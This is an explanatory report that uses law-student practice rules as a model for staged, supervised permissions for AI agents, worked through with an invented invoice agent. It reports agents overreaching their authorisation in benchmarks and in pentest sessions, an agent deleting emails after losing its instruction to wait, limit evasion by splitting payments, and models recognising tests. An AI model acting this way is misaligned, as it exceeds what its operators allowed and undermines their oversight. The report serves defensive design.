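# Student practice rules as a model for giving AI agents supervised, staged authority

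## Student practice rules and AI agent permissions: the background

A student practice rule is a U.S. court or bar rule that lets a qualifying law student do specified legal work for clients before admission to the bar. The student may advise clients or speak for them in court, within stated limits, while an admitted lawyer, called the supervising attorney, oversees the work and is responsible for it. All fifty states have such a rule, according to Georgetown Law Library's *Student Practice Rules*, whether in statutes, court rules, or state bar rules.

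Organisations that deploy AI agents have a comparable problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as sending messages, changing files or making payments. Operators, the organisations that deploy agents, must decide how much an agent may do alone when they have not yet seen it do the job. One answer is staged autonomy, in which the agent starts with narrow permissions under close oversight and can gain wider ones under stated conditions. Student practice rules, which have been in use for more than fifty years, take roughly the same approach, with named supervisors and written limits. How much of the scheme would work for software is an open question, and the answer differs from one part of it to the next.

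### A ban and its exception

American jurisdictions bar people without a law licence from practising law. Colorado made unauthorised practice a crime in 1905 (Colorado Lawyer, 2024). The ban covers more than court appearances. In *(Un)Supervised Student Practice*, Chadwick (2021) counts advising clients and deciding legal strategy among the tasks that can get a non-lawyer into trouble. The ban also applies to law students, whom an article from the State Bar of Michigan classes as non-lawyers with legal knowledge and skills. Without special permission, students cannot represent clients, but they can help a lawyer. Under Massachusetts *Supreme Judicial Court Rule 3:03* (2025), for example, a student needs no such permission to interview witnesses, research a point or draft a brief in a case that someone else is lawfully conducting.

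Student practice rules remove that difficulty for a limited class of people and tasks. In *Conceptualizing Student Practice for the 21st Century*, Mlyniec and Etchison (2015) call this a significant departure from the principle that only licensed lawyers represent clients. They also describe it as unusual internationally, since students in most other countries' law clinics do only what clerks and paralegals do in the United States. The District of Columbia ties the exception closely to the ban. Its Court of Appeals' *Rule 48. Legal Assistance by Law Students* uses the definition of legal practice in the court's rule against unauthorised practice, and students must register with the court's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee before they start.

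Supervision makes the exception tolerable. The bar examination is meant to ensure that new lawyers meet a minimum standard, and students have not yet passed it. According to Chadwick, student practice temporarily waives the examination and relies on the supervising attorney to ensure that standard instead. Chadwick adds that without a compelling justification, the exception would be "simply an arbitrary loophole".

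Unlike law students, AI agents need no license or special permission for most office work. Suppose a company's agent handles 400 supplier invoices a day, reading each one, matching it to an order, entering it in the accounts and arranging payment. No licensing rule stops the company from giving the agent full control of the payment system on its first day. Legal work is an exception because machines cannot join the bar, and the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* reports real doubt about whether legal AI tools for consumers already violate the ban on unauthorized practice. For most other office work, an operator that wants to copy the student practice arrangement must first bar the agent from doing anything, then grant permissions as exceptions.

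### From legal aid to the model rule

Colorado made the first exception in 1909, soon after the state's first prohibition. Mlyniec and Etchison report that it let students appear in court "as if licensed to practice", but only for clients of a legal aid office run by a law school at least ten years old. No other state followed until Wyoming and Massachusetts did in 1957. By then, Massachusetts students had been representing poor clients in civil cases for some time, entering their appearances as "citizens". They relied on a 1935 statement by the state's highest court that free legal aid to the poor was not the practice of law.

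Law school clinics grew in the 1960s, when the Ford Foundation funded them and the civil rights movement brought in students who wanted to work in them. Some judges feared that law professors would turn simple landlord and tenant disputes into test cases and cause backlogs in court. In 1967 the American Bar Association (ABA) called on courts to let third-year students appear under "adequate supervision" for poor clients or for the prosecution. Two years later it published a model rule for states to adopt.

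*Student Practice and the Oklahoma Legal Internship Program* (Viles, 1975) reprints much of the text, which gives two aims: to help lawyers serve clients who could not pay, and to encourage law schools to teach trial work through practice. A student with four semesters of study and a certificate from the law school's dean could appear for any poor person if that person and the supervising lawyer both agreed in writing. The student could also appear for the state in criminal cases. The supervising lawyer had to be in court only when the student represented a criminal defendant with a right to an assigned lawyer, so the student could appear alone in civil cases.

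States adopted the model rule quickly, often in full. Florida's 1970 order, *In re the Florida Bar*, repeats its statement of purpose almost word for word. By 1973, according to Chadwick, forty of the forty-four states with a law school had a student practice rule, and every state has one now.

The ABA dropped the poverty requirement in 1979, without debate. The ABA section that proposed the change argued that the requirement narrowed students' experience for no good reason, and that they should meet clients "from all walks of life". Nobody could make much money from a student's work while all private clients had to be poor. As a side effect of the amendment, a private firm in a state that followed the new text could pay a student a salary and bill wealthy clients for the student's time. Chadwick worries that supervisors in that position will see students as cheap labour.

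Under the original rule, clients had a strong reason to accept an unqualified representative, because they would otherwise have had no lawyer. Training future lawyers was a further public benefit. Neither reason applies to the invoice agent. The company already has clerks who can process invoices, and it wants the agent because the agent is cheaper or faster. That is an ordinary commercial reason, but it is the one reason the 1969 rule was carefully written to exclude, and it discourages spending on supervision.

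### Direct and general supervision

The rules use two kinds of supervision: direct, where the supervisor is present while the student acts, and general, where the supervisor is elsewhere but can be reached within a reasonable time. The Massachusetts rule, in force in its present form since 1 August 2026, defines both. Direct supervision means that the supervising attorney, or a designated colleague from the same organisation, attends the court or agency with the student, except for routine errands such as filing papers or choosing a date for the next hearing. General supervision means that one of those lawyers is available by telephone or otherwise. The Supreme Court of California (2026) makes the same distinction, requiring "general supervision" for some work and the supervisor's "personal presence" for other work.

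Certification is the formal finding that a student may begin a stated kind of supervised work. In Massachusetts, a court clerk makes this finding based on information from the dean. It establishes only general eligibility. Whether certified students can take a particular hearing, and who must be in the room with them, depends on the court, the type of case and the courses they have completed.

General supervision can leave a student with a good deal of responsibility. In *Defending the Supreme Judicial Court Rule 3:03 Student Practitioner Experience*, written for the Boston Bar Association, a former student practitioner recalls a first day in court under the earlier version of the Massachusetts rule. Once each client had consented, the student had a few minutes to meet them before going before the judge. All of that day's clients were released without bail. This is one person's happy recollection,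 not evidence of how students do on average, but it illustrates what a state permits when it excuses the supervisor from attending.

States have never agreed on how much to permit. In the early 1970s, on figures that Viles quotes, twenty-seven states restricted students' private clients to the poor, eight let students represent any individual, and Idaho let them represent only the state. Chadwick's survey, published in 2021, found the differences undiminished:

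- Nine states and the District of Columbia confined student practice to clinics or placements run by law schools. Six more let students into clinics early and into outside work after further study. The remaining states had no such limit.
- Chadwick cites seventeen states as examples of places where a student could make at least some court appearances without the supervisor, though in many of them only with a waiver from the court or the client, or only in certain kinds of case.
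- Four states appear as examples of rules with no requirement of client consent at all. In seven others the requirement of written consent covered only work in court.

California's present rule took effect on 1 June 2026 and the Massachusetts one two months later, so the 2021 entries for both states need checking against the new texts. The variation between jurisdictions matters to anyone who wants to borrow from student practice, because "the student practice model" could mean the District of Columbia's arrangement, with a faculty member in charge of a course, or supervision by a busy private lawyer who can be reached by telephone. Chadwick complains that the second arrangement often provides very little supervision.

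### How software limits an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. An agent's tools are the pieces of software it uses to act. The invoice agent might have five tools: one each to read the mailbox, look up orders, write entries in the accounts, change a supplier's bank details and send payments.

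An agent's model produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as the supplier, amount and date. Ordinary software around the model checks the request against the operator's settings. It can allow the call, hold it until a person approves or rejects it, or block it and return a refusal. If the call is allowed, the tool runs and the result goes back to the model for its next step. For the invoice agent, the company might allow the reading tools, require approval for every payment and block changes to bank details, which are a common target of invoice fraud. Data Science Dojo, a training company, recommends a similar arrangement, with human authorisation for payments above a threshold and for changes to a firm's master records.

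The company could also write "never change bank details" in the text that the model reads before it starts work, and the model would probably comply, but a block of this kind holds even if the model does not. The law has no close equivalent, so the agent's operator is better placed here than a court. No technical control stops a certified student from conceding a point in court that the supervisor said to leave alone; the rule depends on the student's training, the supervisor's attention and the consequences afterwards.

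The advantage has limits, because the software checks the request but has little information about the reasons for it. A payment of £4,800 to a known supplier looks the same whether the invoice behind it is genuine or forged. Broad tools are even harder to control. If the agent also has a web browser logged in to the company's bank, it could still pay through the browser when the payment tool is blocked.

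Feng and colleagues distinguish two things an operator can adjust, which are what an agent is able to do and how autonomous it is. Its abilities depend largely on its tools, while its autonomy is how far its designers intend it to work without involving the user. An agent with many powerful tools could still stop for approval at every step, and one with only a calculator could run all day unattended. They treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from deciding how capable the agent is. Their five levels of autonomy range from a user who directs all the work and calls on the agent for help to a user who only watches.

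Student practice rules list the acts a student may perform and state, for each act, whether the supervisor must be present. The equivalent for an AI agent is a permission level, which defines the actions the agent may take and the supervision each action requires.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* reports that most teams choose between full access and read-only access. AWS sells a product for the middle ground, so it has an interest in reporting that few teams use anything in between, but both extremes are appealing because they are simple to set up. Asking for approval of every action also takes a lot of time. If the person who approves payments for the invoice agent spends one minute on each of 400 invoices a day, the approvals take six hours and forty minutes. A blog post titled *Intern Model of Agent Trust* (2026) argues that an agent that needs approval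 for every tool call is little more than a drafting assistant.

Asking and allowing correspond only loosely to direct and general supervision. A lawyer in the courtroom hears the whole exchange and can step in partway through, whereas a person who answers an approval request sees one proposed act, often without what led up to it. General supervision works because a student who cannot handle a task will usually notice and telephone the lawyer, and an operator cannot assume that an agent will do the same.

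### Published proposals of a similar kind

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between AI agents and student practice rules, so this report builds one from the rules themselves and what is known about agents. The closest published work draws on apprenticeship. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose an agent that gains authority one skill at a time, with a person authorising each step. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the example of a new employee, who commonly starts with supervised, limited or reversible duties and gets broader ones after sustained good work. In both, the organisation that benefits from the work also decides when the newcomer is ready. Student practice rules give part of that decision to people outside the organisation and, in most states, give the client a say too, which is the main reason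 to study them as well as apprenticeship.

A closer parallel comes from medicine. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a proposal to license clinical AI much as states license clinicians. The AI would pass national examinations, complete a supervised "residency" in accredited centres, and then receive a defined scope of practice. Bergman, explaining the idea to Penn LDI, gives the example of a model that provides primary care in a rural clinic. It would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination, then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed the cases. Its licence would run for a year or two. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but it could not prescribe without a clinician. The AI would hold a limited licence of its own, and student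 practice has had something similar. Viles describes how Oklahoma in the 1970s gave its legal interns a "limited license" that ran for one year unless a committee extended it. An applicant first had to find a job under a named supervising attorney, who was responsible for the intern's actions.

Other writers draw on different areas of law. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) analyses AI agents using the common law of agency, the rules about people who act on behalf of others, though it accepts that courts do not currently treat software as a legal agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Kevin Werbach's proposal for a tiered registration system for AI agents, modelled on corporate law. Agency law is mainly useful for working out what an agent owes and who is bound by its acts, and registration for identifying whose agent it is. Neither gives an operator much help in deciding whether, or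 when, an invoice agent should pay bills unsupervised.

### Who plays which part

A student practice rule divides control among several parties. Minnesota Court Rules' *Supervised Practice Rules* (2020) give separate lists of obligations to the law school, the supervising lawyer, the student and the licensing board. The table matches the usual parties with their nearest counterparts for an AI agent. The agent supervisor in the third row is the named person who oversees an agent's work for the operator.

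| Student practice | Part played | Counterpart for an agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court or bar | Makes the rule, certifies the student, can limit an appearance | Regulator | **Poor.** For most agents no outside body grants or refuses authority |
| Law school dean | Vouches for character, ability and training | Independent evaluator, or the agent's developer | **Poor** for a developer, which is vouching for its own product; fair for an evaluator |
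| Supervising attorney | Prepares the student, reviews and signs documents, answers for the work | Agent supervisor | Fair. Both can check work and stop it, but the agent supervisor usually has no professional licence at stake |
| Client | Learns of the student's status and, in most states, consents | User, or person affected | **Poor.** The user and the person who suffers from a mistake are often different people |
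| Student | Does the work, under rules of professional conduct | Agent | **Poor.** The agent has no career to protect, and its operator can alter or copy it |

The top row causes the most trouble. *Law at the Speed of AI* points to a registration duty in European Union law, but that duty covers only the providers of a narrow class of high-risk AI systems, and registering a system does not certify it for a task. At the invented company, the operator would write the permission levels, decide that the agent had met them, employ the agent supervisor and keep the savings. In Massachusetts, the work of setting and applying the rules is divided among a court, a clerk, a dean and a practising lawyer, most of whom gain nothing when a student takes on more work. A judge is also present and can restrict what the student does, but must then allow a postponement if the client needs one for protection.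 No such person watches an invoice agent work. The bank sees each payment, and an auditor may see a sample of payments months later.

An operator can fix some of this. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", which is probably the closest equivalent to a dean's certificate. A third party would issue it to a developer to describe how an agent behaves. Within a company, the finance director could set the permission levels and a separate audit team could decide when the agent had met them, though both would still work for the same employer.

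The client's role is harder to reassign. A law student's client is one person who receives the service, bears the risk and can usually refuse it. With the invoice agent, different people have these roles. The company's staff give the instructions, while the supplier whose payment goes astray has never heard of the agent or agreed to its use.

A dean certifies a particular student, who will still be the same person next month and will have learned something in the meantime. An operator instead certifies a deployed agent's configuration, which consists of its model version, instructions, tools and surrounding software. The operator can change any of these overnight, and a supervisor who watched the old configuration process 8,000 invoices may not know much about the new one.

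## Deciding which actions are allowed at each level

An operator that bars its agent from everything must then list the exceptions. The highest courts of Massachusetts and California each brought a new list of exceptions for law students into force in the summer of 2026. Massachusetts sorts a student's authority mainly by court, and California by the kind of act. Each list fits in a small table, so a clerk or an opposing lawyer can check most of what a student may do without judging the student's talent.

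### Two court rules as permission tables

Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Rule 3:03 sets conditions for a certified student to appear, depending on whether the supervising attorney is present or only reachable.

| Where | Supervisor reachable | Supervisor present |
|---|---|---|
| Six lower courts, including the District, Housing and Juvenile Courts | Two-thirds of the law degree, and training in civil or criminal procedure to match the case | A clinic and a procedure course, both matching the case |
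| Superior Court, civil cases | Not allowed | A civil clinic and a course in civil procedure |
| Superior Court, criminal cases | Not allowed | Two-thirds of the degree and training in criminal procedure; listed hearings only |
| Appeals Court | Not allowed | Notice at least 14 days before the argument |
| Supreme Judicial Court | Not allowed | The court's permission, requested at least 30 days before the argument |
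| State agencies | Two-thirds of the degree | Any certified student |

A second-year student in a housing clinic who has passed civil procedure can argue a tenant's case in the Housing Court with a lawyer alongside. Once the student has finished two-thirds of the degree, they can do the same work while the lawyer stays in the office, on call. In the Superior Court, which tries the most serious crimes, the lawyer must attend however senior the student is.

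A student may handle only a few kinds of criminal hearing in the Superior Court. One is an arraignment, where the defendant answers the charge, if the maximum sentence is less than life imprisonment. Under the same sentence limit, the student may argue whether to dismiss the case or exclude evidence, but only at hearings that take no evidence. At a trial the student may sit beside the lawyer but may not examine witnesses or address the court without the judge's permission. If the client is the defendant, the judge must first confirm in open court that the client understands and approves of the student's part.

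The Supreme Court of California's *Administrative Order 2026-03-18* (2026) lists four kinds of work that students may do. A student with one year of law school has the same permissions as one about to graduate.

| Act | Supervising attorney | Client and tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| Give legal advice or negotiate | Approves the advice or the negotiating plan beforehand; general supervision | No written consent required |
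| Appear at a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial | Approves the appearance and is present | Client consents in writing |
| Appear at a hearing, trial or arbitration | Approves the appearance and is present | Client consents in writing; the tribunal receives a copy and can limit the appearance |
| Prosecute an infraction or a similarly minor offence | Approves in writing; need not attend but must be immediately available | Tribunal approves |

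The version in force until June also required the supervisor's final approval of any negotiation. The new version drops that requirement, so the only required check now comes before the talks. An operator can likewise choose to approve an agent's plan or its finished work.

### What sets the level

Neither rule contains a formula for deciding when the supervising lawyer must attend, but the stakes explain much of where each rule requires it. Under North Dakota's student rule, a lawyer supervising defence work must be present throughout a criminal case if the defendant has a right to an assigned lawyer, but need not attend any other criminal case or any civil one. That right depends largely on whether the defendant could go to jail, so North Dakota reuses a judgement about stakes that courts had already made for another purpose. California excuses the supervisor from a hearing only when the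 worst outcome is roughly the fine for an infraction, the lowest grade of offence. North Dakota draws the line differently for prosecutions, requiring a prosecutor to be present whenever a student appears for the state in a criminal case, however small the charge.

The forum also affects how easily a mistake can be corrected. Advice stays between the student and the client, so a supervisor who hears about a mistake the same afternoon can call the client and correct it. A student's questions at a deposition go into a transcript that the other side will keep, and a concession to a judge may bind the client at once. California requires the supervising lawyer to be present when a student takes a deposition or appears before a judge.

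How closely a lawyer must supervise a task depends largely on whether someone can correct a mistake. California's supervisors must read, approve and sign anything a student prepares for a client, and Massachusetts supervisors must review and sign court papers before the student submits them. Neither state requires the lawyer to be present while the student writes, because the lawyer can review the draft later. But the lawyer has to be present when the student answers a judge, because no one can review the answer before the judge hears it.

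Parts of the Massachusetts list do not fit this pattern. An experienced student may represent a tenant facing eviction in the Housing Court with the supervisor available by telephone, though losing a home is serious and hard to reverse. Yet the supervising lawyer must be present for a dispute over a modest sum in the Superior Court. The list uses the rank of the court as a rough proxy for the stakes. Perhaps Massachusetts accepts the risk because many tenants would otherwise have no representative.

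An operator can do better on this point, because a payment has an amount and the operator can set a limit directly in pounds. It should still define its categories as the courts do, by facts that anyone can look up, such as whether a case is in the Superior Court or carries a maximum sentence of life. A rule that required the lawyer's presence in "important cases" would leave the student to decide which cases were important. Massachusetts does allow some discretion, but gives it to the judge, who can turn away a student who is not ready.

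### Levels proposed for agents

Published schemes for AI agents are vaguer than student practice rules about individual acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks an agent by the role left to its user. At the lowest level, the user is an "operator", meaning here the person at the controls, not the organisation that deploys the agent.

1. As an operator, the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
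2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its part at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives preferences and expert knowledge while the agent plans and does most of the work. The user can pause the agent or request changes but may have no way to take control.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or reaches a consequential action.
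5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

Each level describes a whole agent, and the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would give it one maximum level. The invoice agent does not fit a single level. The company might be content to observe while the agent reads invoices, want to approve its payments, and insist on changing bank details itself. The fourth level also depends on which actions count as "consequential", and Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably identify them. They suggest letting the user specify, before work starts, which actions need approval. This is close to what the courts do, but the only example Feng and colleagues give is a login screen.

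In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil criticise the five levels for offering no way to weigh an agent's abilities or the consequences of its mistakes. Their own method gives an agent two ratings. The capability level, from C1 to C5, records what the agent can do, from recognising patterns to running a whole operation. The allowed level, from A1 to A5, records what the organisation permits, and the capability level limits how high this can be. Reviewers lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the agent needs a redesign.

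The middle levels of their scale matter most for office work. At A2, an agent only gives advice. At A3, it can act, but only if a person approves the action or the organisation can reverse it or limit the damage. At A4, people set goals and constraints at the start but do not approve individual steps, some of which may be irreversible.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that ExxonMobil runs at a lower level of autonomy than they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work at A4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair can corrupt data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at A3 but only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is installed in a well.

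Massachusetts makes much the same separation, using coursework as evidence of what a student can do and the court's rank to decide what the student may do. The ExxonMobil method doesn't define an answer to its main question, "Is the risk acceptable?" The company uses internal questionnaires to answer it, and Zheng and colleagues advise readers to use their own or create some. They also admit that reversibility depends heavily on the application. For the sensor system, they justify A3 partly because repairs are reversible, yet they warn that a bad repair can degrade data silently. People can reverse an error only if they notice it. A bank may be able to recall a misdirected payment that a clerk reports within the hour, but it will probably recover much less if the error is discovered only when the supplier complains six weeks later.

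### The invoice agent's permissions

A company can list acts, as the courts do, instead of defining "consequential". In the table below, "general" means the agent acts alone while the agent supervisor is reachable and can inspect the record afterwards. "Approval" means the agent supervisor must release each act before it takes effect, and "blocked" means the software refuses the request. The agent and the figures are invented.

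| Act | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, orders and supplier records | General | General | General |
| Draft accounts entries and payments | General | General | General |
| Pay a known supplier up to £1,000 | Blocked | Approval | General |
| Pay a known supplier more than £1,000 | Blocked | Approval | Approval |
| Add a supplier | Blocked | Blocked | Approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

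Reading does the least damage, but it still needs limits. *OverAct* (2026) measures how often agents use more tools than a user's literal words require, such as when someone asks a banking agent to "check my balance". The standard is deliberately strict, and the paper acknowledges that a user may welcome some of the extra activity. The invoice company, however, is sure that it doesn't want its agent reading the payroll folder, so it should give the agent access to only the invoice mailbox and the order records.

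The rule for drafts follows the way courts treat documents that students prepare. The agent can write any number of drafts without a supervisor present, because no draft takes effect until a person has read it. At level 1, the clerks still make every payment, working from the agent's drafts.

The £1,000 limit determines how much of the agent supervisor's day goes to approving payments. Suppose that 340 of the 400 daily invoices come from known suppliers and are for £1,000 or less. At one minute each, the other 60 take an hour to approve. A limit on single payments is not enough, because an agent could make 340 payments of £1,000 and send out £340,000 in a day without breaching it. If the small invoices average £200, they come to £68,000 a day, so a daily limit of £80,000 would allow normal payments and stop the agent if it began paying out far more. The agent could also get around the £1,000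 limit by splitting a £4,800 invoice into five payments of £960. A weekly limit for each supplier would catch most splitting.

An agent that could add suppliers alone could make anyone a known supplier and then pay them, because the payment limit applies to known suppliers. This is a risk even though adding a supplier looks like clerical work and moves no money. Changing a supplier's bank details is worse, because the money goes elsewhere under a familiar name, so the company blocks the agent from doing it at every level. The agent may draft a request for the change, and a clerk then telephones the supplier on a number the company already holds.

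A table like this can't catch every problem. For example, a £300 invoice from a known supplier for goods that never arrived is within the level 3 limit. The company will therefore want to tell the agent to query anything odd. It might also be tempted to give the agent the whole table as an instruction instead of building the controls.

### Whether agents keep to their limits

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents overreach, meaning they take an action outside what the user or operator authorised, whether or not it does harm. Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, released in October 2026, has 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases of overreach. The tasks cover ten fields, including office work, finance and healthcare. Each has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of the acts that count as overreach. In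 one, a user asks the agent to find out why some code will not compile and to consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it overreaches by first posting sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

In the test environment, the agent is able to take the forbidden action but can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers questions and refuses improper requests, but never says what is off limits unless asked. An AI judge then reads the record and decides separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it overreached. A person who labelled 100 of the records without seeing the judge's answers agreed with the judge about overreach in 97.

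Zhang and colleagues ran every task on four models, each at low and high reasoning settings and inside three kinds of surrounding software, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, both at the high reasoning setting and in the same software. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one.

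Of the 6,327 runs that finished the task, 19.1% included overreach, and across the 24 configurations the correlation between completion rate and overreach rate was zero. A company that checks only whether its invoices are correct would therefore learn very little about whether the agent stayed within its permissions.

On matched tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures, such as an approved route that takes more steps than a shortcut (23.5% of runs), than when someone had planted malicious instructions in the material (17.6%). An agent that repeats a job, such as invoice processing, is more likely to overreach at least once. When Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times on each configuration, 24.3% of the task-configuration pairs produced overreach at least once.

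These rates can't be used to predict how the invoice agent will behave. Zhang and colleagues started from cases in which agents had already gone wrong and built the pressure into the tasks, which lasted only minutes. More importantly, the tasks test whether an agent can infer the limits of an instruction without stating which act is forbidden. A written ban on changing bank details ought to be easier to follow.

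Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached less often, in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap remains after adjusting for the model, the software, the reasoning setting and the field, but it does not prove that asking prevents overreach, because nobody assigned agents to ask, and an agent may be more likely to ask when the boundary is easy to see. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs where the agent contacted the user, it first did so after the first forbidden act, so an operator that wants to approve actions in advance cannot let the agent decide when to ask.

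There is less evidence about explicit limits, and it comes from individual sessions. *Beyond Automation* (2026) follows people who used language models for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weak points. The participants told the models at the start which networks they could test. In one session, the user asked the model to check two authorised networks, and it found another and tested that too. In a different session, the model included an out-of-scope network in its suggestions, and the user picked it. The model later identified the network as outside the original scope but continued, treating the user's choice as permission.

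The sessions do not give a rate, but the second one shows that a busy person who approves an agent's suggestion may widen a written limit without intending to. The invoice company can prevent this by having each approval release one payment and leave the permission table unchanged.

Strict limits need not prevent much useful work. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks with no attacker involved, each offering a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. On 86.18% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without exceeding its authorisation, so an operator that blocks the shortcut will usually leave the agent a way to finish.

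### The deleted inbox

An agent can also lose an instruction while it is working. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to her posts, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it to shut down its processes.

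Yue blamed compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary because a model can take in only so much text at once. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and by her account the summary left out the instruction to wait. She also said that she had beforehand removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one. The story rests on her account alone, and sources differ on the damage. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete them.

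Later research makes her explanation plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent that obeys nearly the same instruction at first but, after compaction, deletes ten emails without approval when the user prompts it to continue. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) finds that summaries of real programming sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. On standard tests of models with very large text limits, forcing compaction barely changed the scores. An operator watching the agent's output would see the work continue as normal after the agent had lost an instruction restricting its actions.

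When Yue complained, OpenClaw replied that it had saved the approval requirement to its memory as a hard rule. A saved rule may well survive the next compaction, but it is still text that the model has to read and follow. A mail tool that held every deletion until Yue approved it would have protected the inbox, because compaction changes the text that reaches the model but not the tool's settings.

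### Limits that software must enforce

Instructions are enough when a person will see the work before it takes effect, or when a mistake is easy to undo. The company can tell its agent how to classify an expense, which invoices to handle first and how to word a query to a supplier. The company needs software to enforce any limit if breaking it would send money or private information out of the company, destroy a record, or probably go unnoticed.

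Software must also protect whatever the other limits depend on, even when no money is at stake. The supplier list is one example, and the agent's own settings are another, since an agent that could edit them would in effect hold every permission in the table. For the invoice agent, the software should enforce the following:

- The agent cannot change bank details at any level.
- A new supplier becomes active only after the agent supervisor approves that supplier.
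- The £1,000 limit on unapproved payments applies together with the weekly total for each supplier and the daily total for all of them.
- A payment that does not match an order goes to the agent supervisor.
- The agent can reach the bank only through the payment tool, and has no browser logged in to the company's account.
- The agent cannot edit its permission settings or the log of its actions.

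Checking that an invoice matches an order is easy to get wrong. If the agent confirms the match by filling in a field, the software is relying on the agent's own report. The payment tool should look up the order and compare the supplier and amount itself.

No setting can express "do not pay if something looks wrong", so that rule has to remain an instruction. An agent that follows it may catch a forged invoice that passes every fixed check. But the company should set its payment limits assuming the instruction will sometimes fail. With a daily limit of £80,000 and a review every Friday, the agent could make up to £400,000 in mistaken payments before anyone looked. A company that could not bear that loss needs a lower limit or an earlier review.

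## Checking the agent before its first task and telling the people affected

A list of permitted acts does little good unless someone has checked the student or agent who will perform them. Massachusetts and California both require a check before a student first appears for a client. They rely on signed statements from people who know the student or will be responsible for what the student does, and neither state tests the student on courtroom work.

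### What a student needs before starting

Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's student practice rule, the law school's dean applies to the court's clerk and attests to the student's "character, legal ability, and training". The dean also confirms that the student has finished the first year of law school and a course in legal research and writing, and has taken or is taking courses in legal ethics and in evidence or trial practice. The student must tell the dean in writing that they know the rules of professional conduct, the rules of civil and criminal procedure, and the student practice rule.

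The same application ties the student to one placement by naming the clinic, public body, legal aid organisation or law firm, the starting date, and the supervising attorney, with that attorney's registration number. The supervising attorney must then check separately that the student is prepared for the particular court and knows its rules, so a dean who is unfamiliar with the Housing Court doesn't have to judge whether a student is ready for it.

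California requires less of the law school. A dean or registrar declares that the student meets the rule's requirements, which for most students are a completed first year and good academic standing. Until June, students also needed courses in evidence and civil procedure, but the Supreme Court of California dropped that requirement. The supervising attorney signs a second declaration accepting professional responsibility for the student's work. Both signatures must be no more than 30 days old when the student applies, and the State Bar will refuse an application that contains a material misrepresentation.

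A dean's statement is fairly weak evidence. Chadwick points out that the ABA's 1969 model rule required deans to certify good character and adequate training but not to approve the placement or the supervisor. Chadwick suggests that deans could take the duty more seriously, but supervision remains the more important safeguard.

### Who could vouch for an agent

Each part of the student's application has a rough equivalent for an agent.

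| For a student | For an agent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's opinion of ability | Tests on the operator's own past work | A high average can hide unreliable results |
| Dean's opinion of character | Tests that offer the agent a forbidden shortcut | The model may recognise the test |
| Required courses | Direct tests of the work | The operator must know what a correct result looks like |
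| Written statement that the student knows the rules | A test case for each rule | An agent can produce the statement and still break the rule |
| Supervising attorney's declaration | Agent supervisor's signed declaration | The supervisor may have no power to refuse |
| Named placement | Named configuration and workplace | The operator can change either one overnight |

Developers already publish something like a dean's letter when they release a system card, which describes a new model and the tests they ran before release. The card can help a company choose a model, but the developer has not tested the model with that company's instructions, tools and suppliers.

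The operator can test ability more directly than a law school can. A company can run a thousand old invoices through an agent overnight and compare the results with what its clerks entered at the time. A law school can't put a student through that many hearings, so it relies on courses as a proxy for ability.

### Tests that models recognise

A dean judges a student's character after knowing the student for at least a year, but an operator has to judge an AI agent by testing its conduct. The test results are misleading if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

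Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and work sessions, with up to five questions about each record. One question was whether the interaction was part of a real workflow or an assessment. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

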